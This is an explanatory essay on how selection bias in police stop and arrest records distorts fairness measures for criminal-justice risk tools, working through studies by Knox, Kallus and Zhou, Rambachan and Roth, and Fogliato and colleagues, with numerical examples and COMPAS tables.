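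Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people. They stop 100 people of each race for assault. They also stop 300 Black people for jaywalking but ignore white jaywalkers. Whatever the person's race, officers use force in 40% of assault stops and 10% of jaywalking stops. They therefore use force against 40 of the 100 white people they stop (40%) and 70 of the 400 Black people they stop (17.5%), so the records seem to show bias against white people. But among everyone the officers see, 4% of white people and 7% of Black people experience force. The difference comes from the 30 Black people who experience force after being stopped for jaywalking.

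Knox and colleagues define the effect of race by imagining that a person of another race takes the civilian's place in an encounter, with the place, time and conduct unchanged. Officers would stop some people whatever their race, and would stop others only if they belonged to a minority. Let ρ be the share of recorded minority stops that would not have happened to a white person. If everyone in the minority stops had been white, a share ρ would not have been stopped and so would have faced no force, and the rest would have faced force at the rate seen in white stops. The effect of race on the people in minority stops is therefore

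force rate in minority stops − (1 − ρ) × force rate in white stops.

The usual method compares the two force rates directly, which amounts to assuming ρ is zero. In the jaywalking example ρ is 0.75, because 300 of the 400 stops of Black people were for jaywalking. The formula gives 17.5% − 0.25 × 40% = 7.5%, or the 30 people out of 400. The direct comparison gives 17.5% − 40% = −22.5 percentage points.

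Knox and colleagues applied their method to about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed in the usual way. The share of stops of Black people that would not have happened to white people, ρ, can't be calculated from the stop records, so they took it from two earlier studies. One compared stops with the previous year's arrests by precinct, race and type of crime, and its results imply that ρ is about 32%. The other found that 3.8% of stops of white people produced evidence of the suspected crime, compared with 2.5% of stops of similar Black people. If discriminatory stops never produced evidence, they would have to make up 34% of stops of Black people (1 − 2.5/3.8) to explain this gap, and more if they sometimes did.

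Correcting the usual method for selection bias raised the estimated number of Black and Hispanic people whom officers handcuffed because of their race from about 10,000 to about 56,000. Of the nearly 780,000 recorded uses of force against Black and Hispanic people, the estimated share that was discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%.

Knox and colleagues have since published two corrections. In *Erratum* (2020), they changed a misquoted result for Hispanic people pushed against a wall from eleven times the usual estimate to nine times. In *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black people in a table of results by severity of force. The corrected numbers differ slightly and don't change the conclusions.

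The assumptions matter more than these errors. Knox and colleagues assume that officers record every use of force and never stop a white person they would have let pass had that person been Black. They also assume that, after statistical controls, officers meet people of different races in comparable circumstances. They argue that the usual method fails even if this assumption holds, and they do not defend the assumption as realistic. They also assume that force is at least as likely in stops that would happen regardless of the person's race as in discriminatory stops.

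The direction of the bias depends on that final assumption, as the political scientist Macartan Humphreys points out in an undated note, *Bias both ways*. Humphreys imagines a city with two kinds of officer. Diligent officers stop 50% of the white people and 60% of the minority people they see, and seldom use force. Lazy officers stop 10% of the white people and 20% of the minority people they see, but use force against 90% of the minority people they stop. Lazy officers make a quarter of minority stops and a sixth of white stops. The records show force in 37.5% of minority stops and 10% of white stops, a gap of 27.5 points. This slightly overestimates the true effect among people who were stopped, which is 25 or 26 points, depending on its exact definition. Humphreys finds no mistake in the proofs, but the example shows that selection by police can also exaggerate discrimination if the officers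 who discriminate most in their stops are also the most violent.

### When records from a later stage are enough

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that selection on arrest does not invalidate every later comparison made with court records, such as those used to study prosecutors, judges or risk tools. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the case files of arrested people and decides whom to charge. The officer's perception of a suspect's race may have affected the arrest, but the prosecutor forms a separate perception later, from the file. A researcher could in principle change the race stated in the file and see whether the prosecutor's decision changes. Gaebler and colleagues want to measure the average effect of that change among arrested people.

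Arrest records are provably enough to measure the effect of race on prosecutors' charging decisions under two conditions. The first, called subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded details, race is unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide if the file said "Black" or if it said "white". This fails if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher never sees, and such statements are more common in white suspects' cases. The second condition, overlap, is that every kind of case includes suspects of both races. The researcher can then compare charging rates for Black and white suspects within each kind of case and average the differences.

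Gaebler and colleagues simulated charging decisions after police had discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports. When the researcher had everything the prosecutor used, the estimates of discrimination in charging were accurate, however biased the arrests were. Without the police reports, the estimates were too low. In the simulation, arrested Black people were less likely to have been seen dealing or buying drugs, so prosecutors had weaker cases against them, and a researcher without the reports could not account for this.

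The researchers then looked at about 26,000 felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black suspects and 50% of white suspects. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offence and other details, the rate for Black suspects was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white suspects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An unrecorded factor as influential as criminal history could not have made the adjusted rate higher for Black suspects, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have changed the result considerably.

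In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied that subset ignorability is not believable for police violence. An officer's unrecorded mood or suspicion can affect both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force. Even if officers met otherwise identical people of each race, the people they stopped would differ, as in the jaywalking example. Subset ignorability could then hold only if separate statistical biases happened to cancel exactly. They list situations in which it would hold without that coincidence, such as when there is no discrimination in stops, or when no unrecorded factor affects both the stop and the later decision.

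A prosecutor who works only from a file that the researcher can also read fits the second of these situations fairly well, but an officer who makes both decisions within a minute does not. Gaebler and colleagues accept that this makes the use of force hard to study. The two groups disagree more about how many real studies resemble the prosecutor's case than about the mathematics. Knox and colleagues have the stronger argument on police violence, because the same unrecorded suspicion very plausibly affects both decisions.

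A risk tool is an even clearer example of a later decision-maker than a prosecutor, because it calculates a score only from a fixed list of inputs. Someone who has those inputs can use arrest records to check whether the tool gives different scores to Black and white defendants who are otherwise alike. A false positive rate, however, covers everyone who did not reoffend, whatever their charge or record, so it changes when police arrest a different mix of people. The result of Gaebler and colleagues therefore supports using arrest records to study how a tool or prosecutor treats similar cases, but gives no reason to expect error rates among arrested people to match those in the full population.

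### Which population is the right one

The main objection is that a bail tool scores only people whom police have arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel, for instance, take the relevant population to be the defendants about whom judges have to make a decision. A judge can release or detain only those defendants, and cannot undo their arrests. In the two-group example, an arrested person who will not reoffend has a 30% chance of being wrongly flagged if they are from group A, and a 20% chance if they are from group B. If the flag leads to detention, the defendant from group A has the stronger complaint about the court, regardless of how many residents each group has.

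The objection is right about the judge's decision, but governments also decide where to send police, which offences to pursue and whether to use a tool at all. Mitchell and colleagues argue that technical definitions of fairness take certain policy choices as given, including the population, the goal of the policy and the options open to the decision-maker. They compare this to lending, where a model scores only people who apply, and lenders may already have discouraged some groups from applying.

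In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) distinguish internal from external fairness. They call a tool internally fair if it passes a test that uses only its output and the available data. External fairness depends on what would have happened under fair conditions that nobody has observed, such as police treating Black people exactly as they treat similar white people. Berk and colleagues argue that a tool cannot be held responsible for where police patrol, how they behave or how easy it is to get a gun, and that it is unrealistic to expect a fair tool to repair the whole justice system.

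This is a useful warning against blaming a developer for a police department's choices, but internal tests still depend on policing. Berk and colleagues concentrate on prediction parity, which requires that the tool flag the same share of each group. The test uses no data on reoffending, so label bias in the recorded outcome cannot distort it, but the result still depends on whom police arrested. Adding the 1,640 hypothetical arrests in Broward County would remove most of the disparity by lowering the share of Black defendants flagged from 59% to 41%, compared with 35% of white defendants. Their definition of external fairness does not account for this either. It replaces the rearrests of Black defendants with those that would have occurred under equal treatment after release, but the test still includes only people whom police had brought to court.

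"Error rate for the full population" can mean at least three things, so anyone who wants one has to say what it should measure. Suppose that 9,000 residents of group A and 8,000 residents of group B will commit no crime in the next two years, including the 200 and 450 in the first table. Suppose also that the tool would flag 440 of these residents in group A and 310 in group B if the court ran it on the ones police did not arrest.

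| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate among arrested people | 30% | 20% |
| Arrest and score together: arrested and flagged, among all who will commit no crime | 0.7% (60 of 9,000) | 1.1% (90 of 8,000) |
| Tool applied to everyone: flagged, among all who will commit no crime | 5.6% (500 of 9,000) | 5.0% (400 of 8,000) |
| Harm per resident: arrested and wrongly flagged, among all residents | 0.6% (60 of 10,000) | 0.9% (90 of 10,000) |

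Group A does worse among arrested people and when the tool scores everyone, while group B does worse on the other two measures. All four measures are correct, and they suit different decisions.

Judging arrest and score together gives the chance that someone who will commit no crime is arrested and labeled high-risk. People who are never arrested count as not flagged. This is the right measure for a legislature or county government that is responsible for both the police and the courts and wants to know whether the whole process treats innocent people equally. It is a poor way to judge a tool's developer, because changes in policing can change the result even when the tool stays the same.

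Applying the tool to everyone removes the effect of current arrest policy. This is the right measure if a police department plans to score residents who have not been arrested, and it can help a court foresee how a tool would behave if police began to arrest different people. However, many tools need a current charge, which people who were not arrested do not have. An auditor would have to invent one or leave it out, and either choice changes the tool. If a bail tool will continue to score only arrested people, the rate for everyone describes a use of the tool that will not occur.

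Harm per resident measures how much wrongful flagging each community bears. It suits decisions about enforcement, such as whether to keep arresting people for drug possession, and about where to fund legal aid. An analyst could also count days in jail instead of flags. The county that Gaebler and colleagues studied shows why harm per resident should be measured separately. Its prosecutors received 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession by Black or white people and charged 46% of them, with almost no difference by race. But Black people made up 62% of those charged, far more than their share of the county's residents. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that even unprejudiced charging decisions can impose a heavy and unjustified burden if the community does not want such cases prosecuted.

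The number of residents only roughly approximates the number of people at risk of arrest, since police often stop people who live elsewhere. A group in which more people commit crimes may have more arrests, and so more wrong flags per resident, even if police treat everyone alike. A gap in harm per resident is therefore a reason to examine arrests and scores separately, but it does not by itself prove that the police or the court discriminates.

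These measures can also lead to opposite remedies. To lower group B's harm per resident to group A's by changing the tool alone, the court would have to flag only 60 (13%) of the 450 arrested people in group B who will not reoffend. An arrested person from group A would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from group B. If police instead stopped making the 250 extra arrests for minor offences, the tool would flag 60 of 200 such people in each group, which would equalize both the false positive rate and the harm per resident. An auditor who looked only at group B's court records would see its false positive rate rise from 20% to 30%.

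## Why a tool corrected on police data can stay unfair in the population

A developer who finds that a tool has unequal false positive rates can remove the gap by setting a separate threshold for each group. Moritz Hardt and two colleagues published the standard method in 2016. But the developer has to choose the thresholds using the people in the records, and police may have selected those people differently in each group. If so, the error rates will match in the records but not in the population. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) named this gap residual unfairness and worked out when it arises and which group it harms.

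### An example with three levels of suspicion

Suppose a police department wants a tool to help officers decide whom to search for weapons. The tool rates how suspicious each person looks as low, medium or high, and innocent Black and white people get the same mix of ratings. Until now, officers have stopped white people mainly when they looked suspicious, but have stopped Black people with little regard to how suspicious they looked.

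| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All innocent people, of either race | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Innocent white people whom police stopped | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Innocent Black people whom police stopped | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The developer has only the stop records, and sets the thresholds so that the tool flags 20% of the innocent people of each race in those records. To do this, the tool flags every white person rated "high". Only 10% of the innocent Black people in the records are rated "high", so the tool flags them and a random half of the Black people rated "medium". An auditor checking the same records would find a false positive rate of 20% for both races.

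When the department uses the tool on everyone, the tool flags 10% of innocent white people and 20% of innocent Black people (the 10% rated "high" plus half of the 20% rated "medium"). It flags half of the Black people rated "medium" but none of the white people with the same rating.

A tool that flagged only people rated "high" would wrongly flag 10% of each group in the population. But in the stop records it would flag 20% of innocent white people and 10% of innocent Black people, so the same auditor would conclude that this fair tool was biased against white people.

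### The identity behind the example

Kallus and Zhou describe each person by recorded traits X, a group A, an outcome Y and two markers, Z and T. Z is 1 if the person is in the data, and T is 1 if the person belongs to the target population, the people the tool will be used on. That population is everyone officers might meet if the tool guides street searches, but it might be only arrested people if the tool is used for bail. The choice of target population matters as much here as it did for the four measures in the previous section.

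The paper treats the favourable outcome as the positive one. Y = 1 means that the person is innocent (or, in its lending examples, will repay), and the score is the estimated probability of innocence. The tool flags anyone who scores at or below their group's threshold. An innocent person who is flagged is therefore a false negative, so the paper's false negative rate is what ProPublica and Northpointe would call a false positive rate.

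Let F(θ | a, Z = 1) be the share of innocent people from group a in the data who score θ or lower, and F(θ | a, T = 1) the same share in the target population. If θ is the group's threshold, these are its false positive rates in the data and in the population. The difference between them is the group's shift:

Δ(a, θ) = F(θ | a, Z = 1) − F(θ | a, T = 1).

The developer picks thresholds θ(a) and θ(b) that give both groups the same false positive rate in the data, say q. In the population, group a's rate is then q − Δ(a, θ(a)) and group b's is q − Δ(b, θ(b)). Subtracting the first from the second gives Kallus and Zhou's identity:

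group b's rate − group a's rate in the population = Δ(a, θ(a)) − Δ(b, θ(b)).

In the example, q is 20%. The shift is 10 percentage points for white people and zero for Black people, which leaves a 10-point gap against Black people.

The identity is arithmetic, and it holds however police chose whom to stop. It also shows that stopping one group more often does not by itself cause residual unfairness. Suppose officers stopped a random 5% of white people and a random 50% of Black people. The innocent people in the records would then resemble innocent people in general, both shifts would be zero, and the corrected tool would be fair in the population too. Kallus and Zhou prove this for any selection that depends on race alone. Residual unfairness arises when officers apply different standards of suspicion to different groups.

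### When the gap harms the group that police treated more harshly

Kallus and Zhou call this difference in standards "disparate benefit of the doubt", and describe a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, innocent people from group a look more suspicious in the data than in the population, because police stopped them only when they had some reason to. For group b the opposite is true, or there is no difference. In symbols,

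Δ(a, θ) ≥ 0 and Δ(b, θ) ≤ 0 for every θ,

with at least one shift that is not zero throughout. Economists call this kind of ordering between two distributions first-order stochastic dominance. When it holds, no thresholds that equalise the rates in the data can leave group a worse off in the population, and at least one choice leaves group b worse off. If the shifts are nonzero at every threshold between 0 and 1, every corrected tool harms group b, apart from one that flags everybody or nobody. The three-level example meets the strong condition, since the shift for Black people is zero throughout.

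Kallus and Zhou doubt that the strong condition often holds. Officers looking for weapons will usually prefer to stop people who look suspicious, whatever their race, and both shifts will then be positive. The weak condition requires only that group a's shift be larger:

Δ(a, θ) > Δ(b, θ′) for all θ and θ′ within some range.

If both groups' thresholds fall within that range, the tool wrongly flags a larger share of group b in the population. Suppose that in the example the innocent Black people in the stop records had been rated 60% low, 25% medium and 15% high. To flag 20% of them, the tool would flag everyone rated "high" and a fifth of those rated "medium". In the population it would then flag 14% of innocent Black people (the 10% rated "high" plus a fifth of the 20% rated "medium"), against 10% of innocent white people. The rate is 6 points lower in the population than in the stop records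 for innocent Black people and 10 points lower for innocent white people, which leaves a gap of 4 points.

The weak condition has a looser version for groups whose scores already differ. If the innocent people from group a in the data look less suspicious overall than those from group b, the inequality only has to hold where θ is at least θ′.

Many different tools can meet the weak condition. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants from two groups and a lender that had approved people based on their bank accounts and missed payments. On average, the underprivileged group had fewer accounts and more missed payments. A tool could approve creditworthy applicants in the lender's data at the same rate in both groups, at any rate from 58% to 95%, and still disadvantage the underprivileged group among all applicants.

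The direction of the harm depends on how people entered the data. Kallus and Zhou took real records of credit card holders and removed the 10% with the lowest incomes. Over a range of thresholds, a tool corrected on the remaining records would disadvantage younger people. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the corrected tool would disadvantage older people. A corrected tool therefore doesn't always harm the group that has historically fared worse, and an analyst has to know something about how people were selected to tell which group it would harm.

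The same reasoning applies to guilty people and the false negative rate. If police catch white offenders only when the evidence is obvious, for example, the white offenders in the records will be easier for a tool to detect than white offenders in general. A developer who meets the standard known as equalised odds, by equalising both error rates in police data, can therefore still leave either rate unequal in the population.

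### The stop-and-frisk experiment

New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme let officers stop people in public on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than an arrest requires. Officers made around 600,000 stops in 2011, about 90% of which produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou used the programme's records to build a tool for choosing whom officers should stop and search.

They fitted a logistic regression to data on people whom officers had suspected of criminal possession of a weapon, to predict whether a search would find nothing. Its inputs included the precinct, the person's sex, the location of the stop and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. They then set thresholds for each racial group in two ways. The first, equal opportunity, equalised only the share of innocent people the tool wrongly targeted. The second, equalised odds, also equalised the share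 of armed people it missed. They estimated citywide error rates using the number of residents of each race in each precinct from the 2010 American Community Survey.

In each cell below, the first figure is the rate in the stop data and the second is the estimate for the city.

| | Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted | Equalised odds: innocent people targeted | Equalised odds: armed people missed |
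|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% → 11% | 14% → 15% | 20% → 22% |
| Black | 11% → 14% | 14% → 17% | 20% → 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% → 15% | 14% → 19% | 20% → 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% → 20% | 14% → 22% | 20% → 12% |
| Other | 11% → 16% | 14% → 17% | 20% → 18% |

The tool corrected for equal opportunity and the one corrected for equalised odds both pass a fairness test on the stop data. But across the city's population, both target a smaller share of innocent white people than of innocent people in any other group. With the equal opportunity tool, the share for white Hispanic residents is almost twice the share for white residents. The equalised odds tool is also most likely to miss armed people who are white.

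Equalised odds narrows the largest gap in wrongful targeting from 9 percentage points to 7. Kallus and Zhou attribute this to the extra randomness the method needs, which makes the tool depend less on people's traits. But the tool also targets more innocent people in every group, and it misses more armed people in every group except Black Hispanics, for whom the share missed falls from 22% to 15%.

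In New York, the white rate hardly changed in the population and the other groups' rates rose, so the innocent people police stopped in those groups looked less suspicious than the estimated population. In the three-level example, by contrast, the white rate fell and the Black rate did not change. Geography probably explains the difference. The city estimate gives more weight to precincts where officers made few stops per resident. If those officers stopped people only on stronger grounds, their stops would have higher suspicion scores.

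### How reweighting works

To estimate the rates for the city, Kallus and Zhou gave each stop a weight:

w(x, a) = P(T = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The numerator is the probability that someone with traits x from group a belongs to the target population, and the denominator is the probability that such a person is in the data. People of a kind that police rarely stop get a large weight, since each of them has to stand for many others. The estimated false positive rate for a group is

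total weight of its innocent people whom the tool flags / total weight of all its innocent people.

In the three-level example, of every 100 innocent white people in the stop records, 50 are rated "low". They should represent 70% of the population, so each gets a weight of 1.4. The 30 rated "medium" get 0.67 each, and the 20 rated "high" get 0.5. The tool flags those 20, whose weights total 10 out of 100, so the formula recovers the true rate of 10%. A developer could then choose new thresholds that equalise the weighted rates.

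A bank that keeps its rejected applications can estimate such weights from its own files, because it knows every applicant's traits and lacks only the outcomes for those it rejected. Police keep no file on the people they did not stop, so Kallus and Zhou had to use the census, which records people's race and where they live but not how suspicious they look. They weighted each combination of race and precinct by its share of the city's residents divided by its share of stops.

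This works only if, within each precinct and race, residents are like the people officers stopped in every other respect, which is very hard to believe. Black residents of a precinct, for example, would have to give officers the same reasons for suspicion, and just as often, as the Black people stopped there for suspected weapon possession. Most residents on most days do nothing an officer would write down. The estimates of 11% to 20% are therefore closer to the error rates the tool would have had if officers had made the same kinds of stops but spread them across precincts and races in proportion to the number of residents. They should not be read as the share of innocent New Yorkers the tool would target.

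The assumption also leaves out the mechanism in the three-level example. If officers in the same precinct stopped white people only on strong grounds and Black people on weak ones, the weights could not correct for this difference, because they do not vary with suspicion. The true gap between Black and white residents could then be wider than the 3 points in the table.

Kallus and Zhou also assume that the recorded reasons are not stand-ins for race, but they note in their appendix that Judge Scheindlin raised the possibility that they were in *Floyd v. City of New York*, the lawsuit over the programme. One of the recorded reasons was "furtive movement". If officers wrote this more readily about Black people, the tool would overestimate how suspicious they were, both among people stopped and in the city as a whole.

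Precinct totals are also a rough guide to whom officers meet. In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) extended the method of Knox and colleagues to allow for officers in the same patrol context who differ in how likely they are to meet minority civilians. They used New York's records of police use of force from 2003 to 2013. With plausible levels of discrimination in stops, they too found a substantial racial disparity in force. But if some officers were even modestly more likely than others to meet minority civilians, the disparity might not reflect discrimination in the use of force. Census data showed that most patrol areas were mixed enough for officers to differ in this way. The study does not test a risk tool, but it suggests that the people a particular officer encounters in a precinct can differ considerably from its residents.

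Kallus and Zhou capped the weights at 10. Suppose one precinct has half of a group's residents but only 2% of its stops, so that each stop there should have a weight of 25. With a cap of 10, the precinct counts for 29% of the estimate instead of half. The cap keeps a few unusual stops from determining the result, but it leaves part of the selection bias in place. The cap probably affects white people in lightly policed precincts most. Kallus and Zhou give results for only one cap, and the table has no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller gaps are. The gap of 9 points for white Hispanic residents is less likely to be an accident of the method than the gap of 3 points for Black residents.

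### What fails if officers acted on things they did not record

Reweighting also assumes that data are missing at random, meaning that entry into the data depends only on recorded traits and group. Among people from the same group with the same recorded traits, police must be as likely to stop someone who is armed as someone who is not. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) distinguishes missing at random from three other cases, in which entry is pure chance, depends only on the outcome, or is related to traits, group and outcome together.

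Kallus and Zhou defend the assumption by arguing that whoever makes the selection cannot see the outcome in advance and has only observable characteristics to go on. This argument is reasonable for a bank that decides by formula but much weaker for police, because officers observe a great deal that they never record on the form.

In a hypothetical group of people with identical recorded traits, half look nervous and half look calm. If 20% of the nervous people and 2% of the calm people carry a weapon, the overall share is 11%. But if officers stop only the nervous people and the form does not record nervousness, the records will show 20%. Giving each stop a larger weight will not change that figure, because the data contain no calm people.

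An error of this kind can even favour the group that police discriminate against. Suppose 11% of people in both groups carry weapons, but officers stop all Black people and only those white people who look nervous. They find weapons on 11% of the Black people they stop and 20% of the white people. A tool trained on these records would wrongly rate white people as the greater risk.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal and prove that it holds generally under certain conditions. In their model, officers judge each person's chance of carrying contraband partly from signs that aren't recorded, and search anyone whose chance exceeds a threshold. They set a lower threshold for Black people. The tool learns only from the people they search. Lowering the threshold for Black people further either reduces the risk the tool predicts for them or leaves it unchanged,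 and does not affect its predictions for white people.

They illustrated this with more than 350,000 searches from the New York programme between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons as unrecorded, and simulated different degrees of bias by deleting searches of people with a low predicted chance of carrying contraband. Black people's share of the remaining searches ranged from 80% to 95%. As the simulated officers became more biased, fewer Black people fell in the top half of predicted risk.

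The result reversed when Rambachan and Roth changed what the tool predicted. A tool inherited officers' bias if it predicted whether they would search someone, or whether they would search someone and find contraband. The second outcome counted everyone the officers did not search as carrying no contraband. Arrest data are similar, since they count people who were not arrested as having committed no crime.

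Bias reversal and Kallus and Zhou's "bias in, bias out" concern different errors, so they don't contradict each other. Kallus and Zhou usually assume that the score is accurate and show that the developer chooses the wrong thresholds because the innocent people in the data are unrepresentative. In Rambachan and Roth's model, the score is wrong and nobody has corrected the tool for fairness. Both errors can occur together. Setting a separate threshold for each group would cancel an error that moved all of a group's scores by the same amount, because these thresholds depend only on how people rank within their group. It would not remove residual unfairness, since the identity holds whether or not the scores are accurate.

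The practical effect of unrecorded information is uncertain. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) tested this with a synthetic population based on stop records. Removing 20 recorded circumstances, such as whether the person fitted a description, had only a limited effect on estimates of racial disparity in frisking. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only people whom officers had already stopped, and it removed only information that officers had recorded.

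More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses causal graphs to show how past decisions remove people from a dataset. If an algorithm made those decisions from recorded traits alone, an analyst can still learn the risk of people with given traits, though not how common those traits are in the population. If a person made the decisions using an unrecorded trait that also affects the outcome directly, the analyst cannot learn even the risk, however large the dataset. The paper's example is a judge who notices whether a defendant's family has come to court.

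Economists often deal with hidden selection by modelling the selection process alongside the outcome. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, 2021) adapts the best-known version of this approach, the Heckman model, to fair prediction. The method is for data in which some people's outcomes are missing, whereas stop records contain no data at all on people who were never stopped.

### How far the result extends to other data and other measures

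Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual unfairness appears outside New York. Using COMPAS data from Broward County, they deleted from the training data everyone whose predicted chance of a favourable outcome was below 55%, but left the test data complete. A method designed to equalise false positive rates left a gap of 0.2 percentage points in the training data and 6.1 points in the test data. For false negative rates, the gap grew from 0.6 to 9.9 points.

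Some of that growth may have occurred because models usually perform worse on new data. A cleaner comparison trained another method once with the deletions and once without, then tested both versions on complete data. The gap between groups in favourable predictions was 23 points after training with the deletions and 12 points after training without them. The deletions were artificial, and even the complete file contained only people whom police had arrested, so these figures show that the effect can be large but do not measure its size in Broward County.

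Selection bias affects some fairness measures more than others. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed how selection affects the best possible predictor that has access to group membership. If selection depends only on recorded traits or only on group, the predictor stays calibrated in the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group, but that risk differs from the one stated. If it depends on the outcome together with traits or group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. Police selection probably fits this last and least favourable case, because a stop or arrest can depend on what the person did, how they looked and their race. Equal error rates carry over to the full population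 only in a narrow special case.

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) asked how wrong a fairness test could be if an auditor assumed very little about the missing people. They found selection bias in 85% of the benchmark datasets they reviewed. In one test on census income data, leaving 5% of the population unseen and 5% of the outcomes mislabelled was enough for the worst-case violation of equalised odds to reach its maximum. The most robust test compared the share of each group that a tool flags, and the most fragile compared predictive values. This is consistent with the finding that calibration can survive selection, because calibration survives only if the selection is of a benign kind, and Fawkes and colleagues allow for the worst. The violations that an auditor cannot rule out may therefore be much larger than those that are likely.

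Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study the easier problem in which everyone's traits are known and only some outcomes are missing, as when a bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They prove that a zero fairness gap between groups among accepted people does not guarantee a zero gap overall. Equal opportunity, for example, compares how often applicants who would repay are accepted in each group, so the gap among accepted people is always zero.

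Filling in missing outcomes with predictions can distort a comparison between groups even when the predictions are equally wrong for both. Valdrighi and colleagues show this for a lender comparing the share of each group able to repay. The error in the measured gap is each group's rejection rate multiplied by its average prediction error, with one group's result subtracted from the other's. If the lender rejects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, and overestimates repayment among rejected people by 10 percentage points in both, the measured gap will be off by 3 points (5 − 2).

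Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what an auditor can establish about the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The auditor can find them exactly only under the missing-at-random assumption, and only if every kind of person has some chance of being in the data. Without any assumption about selection, the auditor can usually find only a range, but that is sometimes enough to reject a tool. When accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means flagging equal shares of each group, Liu and colleagues can identify some tools that are inefficient whatever the missing outcomes are, and construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. A court that has the files of every defendant, including those it detained, could in principle apply this method,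 but a police department could not use it to judge a tool for the whole city because it has no files on the people its officers passed by.

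## How reoffending without arrest distorts error rates

Fairness tests can be wrong even for people who are in the records, because an audit counts people who reoffend without being arrested as not having reoffended. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how far a given number of these hidden reoffenders could shift each of the usual measures.

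### One row down in the table

When someone reoffends without being arrested, the data contain the correct risk score but the wrong outcome. If the tool rated the person low risk, a false negative is counted as a correct prediction, and if it flagged the person as high risk, a correct prediction is counted as a false positive.

For one group, let a be the number of people rated low risk with no new arrest, and b the number flagged with no new arrest. Let c and d be the same two counts for people with a new arrest. Suppose the group has h hidden reoffenders, of whom the tool flagged k. The true table is then:

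| | Rated low risk | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | a − (h − k) | b − k |
| Reoffended | c + (h − k) | d + k |

The true measures follow directly:

false positive rate = (b − k) / (a + b − h)

false negative rate = (c + h − k) / (c + d + h)

positive predictive value = (d + k) / (b + d)

An analyst can assume a value for h, but nothing in the data gives k, which could be anything from 0 to h. Each measure rises or falls steadily with k, so its limits are at those two ends:

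(b − h) / (a + b − h) ≤ false positive rate ≤ b / (a + b − h)

c / (c + d + h) ≤ false negative rate ≤ (c + h) / (c + d + h)

d / (b + d) ≤ positive predictive value ≤ (d + h) / (b + d)

These limits hold whoever the hidden reoffenders are, as long as h is no larger than a or b. Tightening them requires a further assumption, because each limit is reached for some possible set of hidden reoffenders. Counting hidden reoffenders can raise the positive predictive value but not lower it, since it can turn wrong flags into right ones but not the reverse.

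### White defendants in Broward County

ProPublica's counts for white defendants scored in 2013 and 2014 are a = 1,139, b = 349, c = 461 and d = 505. Of these 2,454 defendants, 966 (39%) had a new arrest, compared with 51% of Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues asked what the error rates would be if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants were rearrested. There would have to be 296 hidden reoffenders, or 12% of all white defendants, and police would have missed 23% of the white defendants who reoffended (296 of 1,262). For simplicity, the example assumes no hidden reoffenders among Black defendants.

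| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All 296 rated low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 69 of the 296 flagged (23%) | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| 155 of the 296 flagged (52%) | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All 296 flagged | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

The true false positive rate for white defendants could be anywhere from 4% to 29%, and the false negative rate anywhere from 37% to 60%. Neither range includes the figure for Black defendants, so both gaps that ProPublica reported would remain however many of the 296 hidden reoffenders COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe's defence would be less robust, because the positive predictive values would match only if COMPAS had flagged about 33 of them. If it had flagged more, a high-risk label would be more reliable for white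 defendants than for Black defendants.

The two middle rows show the points at which one of the racial gaps would match its recorded size. If COMPAS flagged less than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, the gap in false positive rates would be smaller than recorded and the gap in false negative rates would be larger. If it flagged more than 52%, the false positive gap would be larger and the false negative gap smaller. Between 23% and 52%, both gaps would be larger than recorded.

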